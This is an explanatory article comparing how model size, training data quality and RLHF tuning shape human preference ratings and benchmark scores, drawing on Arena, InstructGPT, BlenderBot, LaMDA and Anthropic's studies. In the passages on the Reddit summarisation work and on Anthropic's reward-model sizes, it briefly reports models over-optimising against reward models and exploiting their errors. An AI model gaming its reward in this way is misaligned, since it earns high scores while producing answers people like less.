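# Model size, training data quality and human preference ratings for chat models

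## What do preference ratings and benchmarks measure?

Researchers have two main ways to grade chat models, which are language models trained to answer people in conversation. They collect preference ratings by asking people which of two answers is better, and they run benchmarks by counting how many of a fixed list of tasks a model gets right. People sometimes prefer the model that scores lower on the benchmarks.

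In November 2026, two evaluations ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines several tests into one index, scored Neon slightly higher than Carbon. On Arena (2026), a public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Neon third with 1,512. Two common explanations for such disagreements are differences in model size and in training data quality.

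### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. "Model size" means the number of parameters. Training starts with random values and changes them little by little, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

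In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example requests with good answers written by people or another model. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples have in common, including their tone, length and layout as well as their facts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on judgments instead of examples. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater (a paid worker or a volunteer user) picks the best one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. People never read most of these answers, so RLHF aims at a prediction of human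 approval. If the original raters preferred long answers, the finished model will probably be wordy.

### Benchmarks and judge models

A benchmark, in the strict sense, is a fixed set of tasks scored against known answers or automatic tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, GSM-8K of school-level math word problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of such tests partly to their low cost and repeatability. It also lists their drawbacks. Closed questions miss the back-and-forth of real use, the test questions can leak into training data, and many complex tasks have no agreed right answer.

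Researchers also use a judge model, a language model that stands in for human raters. The best-known tests of this kind are AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which both originally used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model over a fixed list of instructions. MT-Bench uses open-ended, multi-turn questions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that researchers use judge models because these approximate human preferences at a scale where human raters would be very expensive. Both tests are called benchmarks, although neither relies on an answer key as MMLU does. A high AlpacaEval score means that a language model often preferred the answers, and separate evidence is needed to show that people would prefer them too.

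### Three forms of preference rating

The simplest preference rating is a score on a fixed scale. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, raters read one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. The average has some absolute meaning, since a model whose answers all get 2s is doing badly however other models score. But raters use the scale differently, so one may give a 5 to an answer that another gives a 6, and the problem grows with the number of raters. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparisons for Arena because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

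A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose one model's answer over another's. A win rate of 50% means the two models are evenly matched. A model that wins 70% of the time against a weak opponent may win 40% against a strong one, so win rates against different opponents are not comparable.

An Elo-type score, named after the chess rating system, gets round that difficulty by placing many models on one scale, including pairs that never met. Arena's version rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If model A has score Ra and model B has score Rb, then

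P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

The higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the difference in rating points. This comes to about 51% for a gap of 10 points, 55% for 37 points and 64% for 100 points. Odds of 10 to 1 require a gap of 400 points (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

These conversions show that the models in the Arena table are much closer than their ranks suggest. Carbon's lead over Neon corresponds to an expected win rate of 52%. The model in fifteenth place on 22 November 2026 had 1,493 points, so the leader would beat it in about 55% of decisive votes. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with roughly 8 billion parameters and a score of 1,305, would be expected to win more than one vote in five against the leader.

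In preference ratings, only the differences between scores carry information. Adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, and two excellent models could be as far apart as two very bad ones. A vote records that one answer beat another, not how good either was, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with preference data. A benchmark score is instead an absolute count of successes, on tasks that may or may not resemble what people want from an assistant.

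### From a vote to an Arena score

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, choosing B, calling it a tie, or rejecting both answers as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. In *How It Works*, Arena asks visitors to choose the answer that "best fits your needs", so each visitor decides what counts. No one checks the winning answer for errors, although Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

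Many votes produce no winner. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) examines 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. Visitors chose answer A in 34% of them and answer B in 35%, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. Researchers who reuse the data have to decide how to treat the ties and rejections. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both bad" votes. This makes the formula easier to apply, but it discards the only votes that judge the answers absolutely rather than against each other.

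Arena filters votes before computing scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one filter thins out identical requests from many people, which removes around 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tried to get a model to reveal its name, and a third drops voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast after the models' names appear never count.

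Arena then finds the scores that make the remaining votes most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. The first version of the site used the Elo method, which adjusts two models' scores slightly after each contest. Chiang and colleagues switched because fitting all the votes together gives better statistical estimates. Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so the fit gives less weight to each vote between a common pair. The same calculation can include other features of an answer, and Arena uses this to adjust for style. Finally, Arena converts the scores to the range familiar from chess. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this change purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

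Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the table. With 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone gives a model's win rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That equals about 22 points on the Arena scale, more than half the gap between first and fifteenth place. Most models receive more than the minimum. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which shows the best and worst places it could hold given the margins of error.

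The method has some weaknesses that more votes will not fix. Because the formula gives each model a single number, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Frauen and colleagues warn that such cycles can bias the rankings, and they offer the plain average win rate against all other models as one alternative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points to a different weakness, the assumption that the comparisons are an unbiased sample. Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants of a model in private, and a developer who tests ten and releases the best is partly selecting for luck. To address this, Arena labels such a score preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

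The mix of requests behind the scores has also changed. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted the votes from them. These chats bring longer and harder requests and more programming. They also brought two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had been answering earlier in the chat. Arena says it corrects for both when it calculates the scores.

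A single preference score averages over everyone who voted, but people want different things. Fradkin and colleagues built a statistical model of Arena users' tastes and used it to pick the most suitable of ten models' answers for each user and request. They predict that these picks would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their set, 65% of the time. The chosen models averaged 63 on a benchmark index, against 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a simulation with no live users, but it shows how people can prefer a lower-scoring model even though accuracy was the quality users valued most.

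### What "data quality" can mean

It is hard to assess claims that good data can make up for a small model without knowing what "good" means. People use the word in at least five ways, which apply to different stages of training.

| Meaning | Example of a defect | Stage where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | A wrong date, or code that fails to run | Base training and supervised fine-tuning |
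| Careful writing | Rambling or badly organised answers | Mainly supervised fine-tuning |
| Variety | Thousands of near-copies of one example | Every stage |
| Fit to what users ask | Only quiz questions, when users want help with emails | Supervised fine-tuning, and the requests used in RLHF |
| Reliable preference labels | Raters who guess or hurry | Training the reward model |

A dataset can be excellent in one respect and poor in another. Ten thousand correct, well-written answers to trivia questions would prepare a model badly to explain a contract. Presumably, factual errors in the data lower a model's benchmark scores, while clumsy writing mostly lowers its preference ratings, so an improvement in "quality" could raise one measure without changing the other.

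*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, states that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks "through pruning, deduplication, and curation alone". Data quality is a loose term, and here it mostly means clean and varied text. The word "alone" is hard to accept because models from separate developers differ in many other ways. The chapter's own chart also shows an Olmo 3 model at 78.1% on AIME 2025, a test from a mathematics competition, while the other models shown score above 91%.

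Preference labels differ from other training data because the same kind of judgment is later used to evaluate the model. Most reward models even use the same Bradley-Terry formula as chatbot rankings, but they score individual answers instead of models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers this use less straightforward than ranking chatbots. Arena ranks a few hundred models that are compared repeatedly, whereas a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. If the people who label the training data share a bias with the people who later vote, a model that caters to it will get higher ratings without being more useful.

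### Why size is hard to isolate

The clean way to test the effect of size is to train several models on the same data by the same method and vary only the parameter count. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, and usually they do not know the counts. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Developers that do disclose a model's size may give two figures, because many current models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Arena lists an Nvidia model as "550B-A55B", meaning 550 billion parameters in total and 55 billion active at a time, and either figure can be the relevant measure of size, depending on the purpose.

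Price is the usual substitute for an undisclosed parameter count, since larger models are assumed to cost more to run. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tested this in 2026 on models whose size is public. The correlation between parameter count and the price of input text was 0.45 across all years and 0.80 for models from 2026 alone. But their estimates of undisclosed sizes were very rough. Claude Opus 4.6 came out at 46 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 14 to 150 trillion. GPT-5.2, at $1.75 per million tokens (word pieces) of input, came out several times larger than the more expensive GPT-5.4, because the method fits a separate curve for each year. For the very expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, it produced a figure in the hundreds of thousands of trillions, which they call likely inaccurate.

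Earlier guesses about model size also used speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* combined price with the rate at which a model produces text to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, had around 400 billion parameters. Such estimates also require a guess about the company's profit margin. On Arena's list, Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Gemini 4 Carbon and scores 25 points lower. The price gap may simply reflect different margins at Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't show that the larger model scored lower. Product tier is a somewhat safer guide to size, at least within one company. Google's Flash models are presumably smaller than its Pro models of the same generation, but the tiers don't show by how much.

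Reasoning time also complicates comparisons between models. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much of this they do. Changing this setting can change the answers, the cost and the benchmark results, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points on its "High" setting and at 1,496 with no setting given. A seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and the overview shows no margins of error, so the difference may be noise. Extra reasoning often has a far larger effect on hard mathematics than on everyday chat. Arena also tested the two Gemini models from November at different settings, Carbon at "High" and Neon at "xHigh", so the gap between their scores reflects settings as well as models.

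## Why did raters prefer a small tuned model to one a hundred times larger?

In early 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 was a base model. The small one belonged to the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 models further with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. People preferred it mainly because InstructGPT models usually did what they were asked, whereas GPT-3 often wrote something else. It is harder to tell what the result implies about size, but some earlier, less famous experiments help.

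### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI first showed the effect on a much narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). People who write long Reddit posts often add a short summary, so the researchers had plenty of examples for the models to imitate. After filtering, they kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

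They trained one set of models by supervised fine-tuning on these summaries. For another set they went further and used RLHF, with a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. They tuned the summarizing model to maximize this quantity:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ p_tuned(y | x) / p_supervised(y | x) ]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and r is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty that grows when the tuned model gives a summary a much higher probability than the supervised model did, and β sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only one kind of summary, and its scores for other kinds can be badly wrong. When the researchers weakened the penalty, human ratings rose at first and then fell. Eventually the summaries with the highest reward scores were the ones people liked least.

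Raters compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times as large. Size still helped among the RLHF models, as one with 6.7 billion parameters did significantly better than the small one.

This comparison is fairer than the InstructGPT one in one respect, because both models were trained for the task and both wrote summaries. The supervised model imitated whatever Reddit users had written, including their hasty efforts, while the RLHF model also learned from careful human judgments. Those judgments took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from collecting an equal amount of high-quality example summaries for the supervised model. The RLHF model's advantage may therefore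 come from the method or simply from better data, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward long summaries than people were. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

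In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had favored summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their choices. Raters agreed with researchers in 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other in 73%. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but it reflects one research team's idea of a good summary.

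### Facebook's chatbot and the largest model that came second

A few months earlier, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) had compared versions of Facebook's BlenderBot with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters in open conversation. The researchers first trained the models on Reddit discussions, using about 1.5 billion comments for the two larger models. They then fine-tuned the models, without RLHF, on four much smaller collections of conversations between paid workers. Three of the collections emphasized personality, empathy and knowledge respectively, and the fourth blended all three.

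Raters read two whole conversations side by side and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" In the main test, one conversation in each pair was with Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.

| BlenderBot version | Win rate against Meena |
|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum answer length | 50% |
| 2.7 billion, base training only | 53% |
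| 90 million, fine-tuned, with minimum length | 61% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, with minimum length | 67% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, with minimum length | 75% |

The fine-tuned model with 90 million parameters did better against Meena than an untuned model thirty times its size. This is the same pattern as in InstructGPT, but two years earlier and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The minimum length had an even larger effect. This rule stops the program from ending an answer before 20 tokens and doesn't change the parameters or the training data. Without it, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 9.5 tokens, and raters found the model no more engaging than Meena. With it, the answers averaged 21.3 tokens, compared with 18 for people talking to each other, and the win rate rose by 25 points.

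In a direct comparison, raters preferred a 2.7-billion-parameter model to the largest model, which had 9.4 billion, by 56% to 44%. The smaller model also scored higher against Meena, 75% versus 67%, even though the larger one was better at predicting the text of held-out conversations, which is what base training aims at. Roller and colleagues had no explanation and called for more work on it. The result does not establish a general rule about chatbots, because they report no significance test for the 56%, and the two models scored almost the same against Meena (66% and 65%) when raters were asked which speaker sounded more human.

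The conversations also gave raters few chances to see what a larger model could do. Each opened with "Hi!", lasted about 14 turns and mostly stayed with hobbies, pets and jobs. Roller and colleagues could easily push their chatbots into factual errors, but such errors seldom came up in conversations with paid workers. A version that could look things up in Wikipedia had a 61% win rate against Meena, compared with 75% for the same-sized model without that ability. The researchers also noticed that the larger models contradicted themselves less often, an advantage that short, casual chats would rarely reveal.

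### What size alone improved in LaMDA

An overall preference rating doesn't show which qualities a larger model improves. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google (2022) asked raters about each quality separately. They trained conversational models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words. Raters judged whether each answer made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. They also checked answers against a list of safety rules. To measure "groundedness", they checked whether a known source supported the claims in answers that made factual claims.

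The tuning differed from RLHF. The model wrote several candidate answers and predicted how raters would label each one. It then dropped those with a low predicted safety score and chose the best of the rest. Through further training, it learned to query a search system, a calculator and a translator. The labeled data for all this was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining data.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
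|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, base | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 137 billion, base | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 billion, tuned, with search | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 137 billion, tuned for quality and safety, no search | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% | 67.9% |

Among the base models, a nearly seventyfold increase in size added 13 points to groundedness and 3 to 5 points to every other measure. Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that size alone improves quality and groundedness but does little for safety. The difference between quality and safety is smaller than this implies, since safety rose by 3.2 points and sensibleness by 3.6. The effect on groundedness is much clearer, and they suggest it arises because larger models can memorize more uncommon facts.

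Tuning raised scores on every measure in the table, and it raised specificity far more than size did. The tuned 2-billion-parameter model beat the 137-billion-parameter base model on every measure except groundedness, the only one for which raters had to check facts against outside sources. It lost on groundedness by almost 5 points, even with the help of a search system.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

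In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method from the Reddit experiment to almost anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and trained each in the same three stages.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) with answers written by raters. Raters also wrote most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

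The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. As in the Reddit work, a penalty kept the model close to its supervised version. The researchers also mixed in some of the base model's training text to limit drops in benchmark scores.

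One reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scored the outputs of all three model sizes during training. This makes the sizes easier to compare, because each was trained to raise its score from the same reward model. It also means that part of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training depended on a model more than four times as large.

The whole procedure took far less computing than base training. The final stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640.

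### The raters and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Those who passed wrote the example answers, ranked the outputs for the reward model and did most of the final evaluation.

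These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Choosing between two answers at random would produce about 50% agreement, so their preferences overlapped considerably, but they still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Most comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs, so the averages are more trustworthy than any individual rating.

The customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of them. Another 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers divided the prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test. Half of the test prompts had no more than 49 tokens.

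Raters saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first during the training stages, but to give more weight to truthfulness and avoiding harm in the final evaluation.

### What happened when raters compared the answers

Ouyang and colleagues compared the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 indirectly, by measuring how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a third model, which had 175 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning only. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to the third model's more often than they preferred GPT-3's. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points.

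An 85% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 300 points on an Elo-type scale, nearly nine times the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026.

The published samples show GPT-3 continuing prompts instead of following them, which helps explain the preference. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. Another gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, and GPT-3 supplied the baking instructions that would have come next in the recipe. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so the samples don't show how often this happened, but such responses are typical of a base model.

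So GPT-3 might have been able to do the tasks if given a clearer signal. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a few-shot prompt, which puts some worked examples before the request so that a helpful answer becomes the natural continuation. Two of the researchers competed to write the best prompt, each spending an hour on it. The winning prompt was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

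Even with this prompt, GPT-3 lost to the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 71% of the time and stayed behind the 1.3-billion version. A 71% win rate is a gap of about 155 points on the Elo-type scale, so the prompt had closed roughly half of the original 300-point gap. A good part of GPT-3's deficit was therefore a failure to recognize the task. The other half is harder to attribute, because it may include both real improvements from training and problems that a better prompt could have fixed. The search for this prompt took only an hour.

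The test prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, because most came from customers who were using an early version of it and had learned to write prompts for it. So the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Those prompts tended to set up a text for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly.

### Why a million training examples did worse than thirteen thousand

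GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so perhaps any fine-tuning would have been enough to make raters prefer the smaller model. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues trained 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on two large public collections, FLAN and T0. Both consist of existing research datasets rewritten as instructions, with tasks such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage. The versions they chose had each been trained on about 900,000 examples.

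Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on either the FLAN or the T0 collection raised its rating on the 1-to-7 scale only about as much as the few-shot prompt had.

InstructGPT had the advantage of RLHF in that comparison, so a more telling one is with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning on the raters' roughly 13,000 prompts. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with that model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. All three had 175 billion parameters and learned by imitating examples, but the model trained on the raters' prompts won easily with about a seventieth as many examples as the others.

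Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets favor tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets also have less of the variety found in real users' requests. Fit to what users ask therefore seems to have been the aspect of data quality that mattered most here. However, the people who judged the answers had also written the examples the supervised model was trained to imitate, so some of its advantage may have come from resembling their style.

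As a check, OpenAI recruited a second group of raters from the same suppliers. These raters had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original raters.

The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the individual preferences of 40 people. But both groups worked for the same suppliers under OpenAI's instructions, so this is a modest test of how widely the preference holds.

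### Separating tuning from size

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would. They limited this claim to the kinds of requests their customers made, and the evidence supports it for those requests. It does not support the broader conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that size hardly matters.

If tuning adds T points to a model's score on an Elo-type scale, and going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters adds S points, then the small tuned model is T points better than a small base model and GPT-3 is S points better. Raters preferred the small tuned model, so T is larger than S, but the comparison doesn't show how much larger. If T is around 300 points, as it was for the 175-billion-parameter models, S could be 20 or 250. This assumes that tuning helps small and large models equally, which may not be true. Measuring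 S would require comparing a small and a large model with the same tuning, as in the Reddit experiment, where the larger model won.

The preference also does not show that the small model knew more. On most of the paper's benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored below the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than even the untuned model of its own size. When a task supplied its own source text, as in summarizing an article, the InstructGPT models did make up information less often than GPT-3 (in 21% of answers, compared with 41%), but a model can stick to a supplied text without knowing much about the world.

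The rating procedure probably also understated the value of knowledge. OpenAI generally told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This was sensible, because people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, but it would have removed some of the specialist questions on which a larger model's knowledge should help most.

On some tasks, tuning did not make up for a model's small size. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 and InstructGPT models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The 175-billion InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, so tuning did not clearly help the large model either.

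## What does size change when every model gets the same tuning?

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic measured the effect of size on its own, which the InstructGPT result had left unmeasured. It used a family of models that got the same tuning and differed in little except parameter count. Larger models mostly earned higher ratings, but the gain faded among the largest models. RLHF lowered the small models' benchmark scores but generally not those of the large models.

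### One prompt for five sizes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used hardly any tuning. They gave base models the same long prompt before every conversation. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate, which was enough to make a base model behave like an assistant.

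Anthropic had trained seven such models on 400 billion tokens each, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with each model roughly four times the size of the one before. Raters compared the five largest. A rater typed a request, two models each wrote an answer, and the rater picked the more helpful and honest one. The software put the answers in random order and showed them at the speed of the slowest model, because raters might otherwise have recognized a small model by its speed. This produced about 6,000 comparisons, usually three to five per conversation.

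The researchers then gave each model a score s, choosing the scores that made this sum over all comparisons as small as possible:

log(1 + e^(s_loser − s_winner))

A comparison adds little to the sum if the winner has a much higher score than the loser, and a lot if the result is an upset. Minimizing the sum gives the same Bradley-Terry fit that Arena uses. A one-unit lead in s equals about 174 points on the chess-style scale, or a win rate of 73%.

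The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, so each fourfold increase in size added the same number of points. Going from 200 million to 800 million parameters helps as much as going from 3 billion to 12 billion, although the second step adds fifteen times as many parameters.

The score hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion parameters. Model size grew fourfold, roughly as it had in each of the three previous steps, so the line predicted a gain about a third as large as the total gain from 197 million to 13 billion.

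### Why the line went flat

Askell and colleagues did not believe their two largest models were equally capable, and they blamed the rating process. The raters were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who received only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. Too few comparisons is an unlikely cause, since the researchers collected somewhat more for the larger models than for the smaller ones.

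Careless voting would make the line less steep but leave it straight, so it does not quite explain the plateau. Suppose the better of two models would win 64% of careful votes, a gap of 100 points, but half of the votes are random. Its win rate drops to 57% and the gap to about 49 points, and the gap between every other pair of models shrinks in the same way. A plateau requires raters to have more trouble telling two good answers apart than two bad ones.

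Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), gives that idea some support. A reward model trained to predict raters' choices was right 74% of the time on answers from the earliest models and 67% on answers from the best ones. The raters also agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, well below the agreement OpenAI had reported for its trained raters.

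Other explanations are conjecture. The raters chose their own topics, and if most asked for everyday advice, the 13-billion-parameter model may already have been good enough. The amount of training text could also matter. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, which is about 31 tokens per parameter for the 13-billion model and fewer than 8 for the 52-billion model, so the largest model may have been furthest from its potential.

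The size of the gaps also depends on details of the test. When Anthropic compared similar models again in 2022, the scores were closer together. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models picked each next word, and perhaps also to raters having grown used to better answers. The number of points gained from a fourfold increase in size can therefore differ between studies.

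### The same feedback for seven sizes

For the 2022 study, Anthropic applied RLHF to the whole family of models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Raters talked to a model about anything they liked and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Roughly 20 people supplied most of the data.

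The starting point was a set of models trained through "context distillation" to make the same predictions without the 2021 prompt as they would make with it. There was no supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people.

In Anthropic's model family, ratings rose with size both before and after RLHF. Small models improved a great deal with RLHF, and larger ones improved by about the same amount and stayed ahead. Separating the effects of tuning and size in the InstructGPT result required assuming that tuning adds about as many points to a small model as to a large one, which was approximately true in Anthropic's family.

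Bai and colleagues connect the parallel lines to a regularity they saw during training. They measured how far a tuned model had moved from its starting point by a quantity called the KL divergence, D. This is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model makes an answer than the original model did. For much of the training, the reward followed

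reward ≈ r₀(N) + k√D

where r₀(N) is the score of the untuned model with N parameters. When every model trained against the same reward model, the slope k was about the same for all sizes. Size set the starting height, and tuning then added about the same reward for the same amount of movement. If this holds in general, a developer could measure k on a small model and use it to predict roughly how a large one will turn out.

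The same tuning suited some sizes better than others. Nearly all the comparisons used answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so the reward model had to judge kinds of answers it had rarely seen, and the small models were harder to train stably. The researchers found it interesting that models more than fifty times smaller could learn from this feedback at all.

The reward model's size also mattered. In one set of runs, Anthropic trained each model against a reward model no larger than itself. The small models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model because they had learned to exploit the errors of their own weaker reward models. A small chat model therefore gains something from a larger reward model, as the smallest InstructGPT did from its 6-billion-parameter one.

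Anthropic also held size constant and varied the feedback. It trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the start of the project, while the other used an even mixture that included answers from later, better models. Raters clearly preferred the second model. Comparisons between good answers seem to help a reward model learn distinctions that it can't learn from mediocre answers.

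### How RLHF can lower benchmark scores

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other tasks. Researchers call the loss in benchmark scores an alignment tax. The name reflects a worry that developers will have a reason not to use the safer and more helpful version of a model if it is also less capable.

The loss probably occurs because base training gives a model many abilities that depend on the same parameters, and RLHF changes those parameters to raise the reward on requests like those in its training set. If few of these requests involve translation, an update that makes the model slightly better at brainstorming and slightly worse at translating still raises the reward, and such losses add up over many updates. A model can also keep an ability but stop showing it. If raters like full explanations, for instance, the tuned model may no longer answer with just the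 short phrase in a benchmark's answer key.

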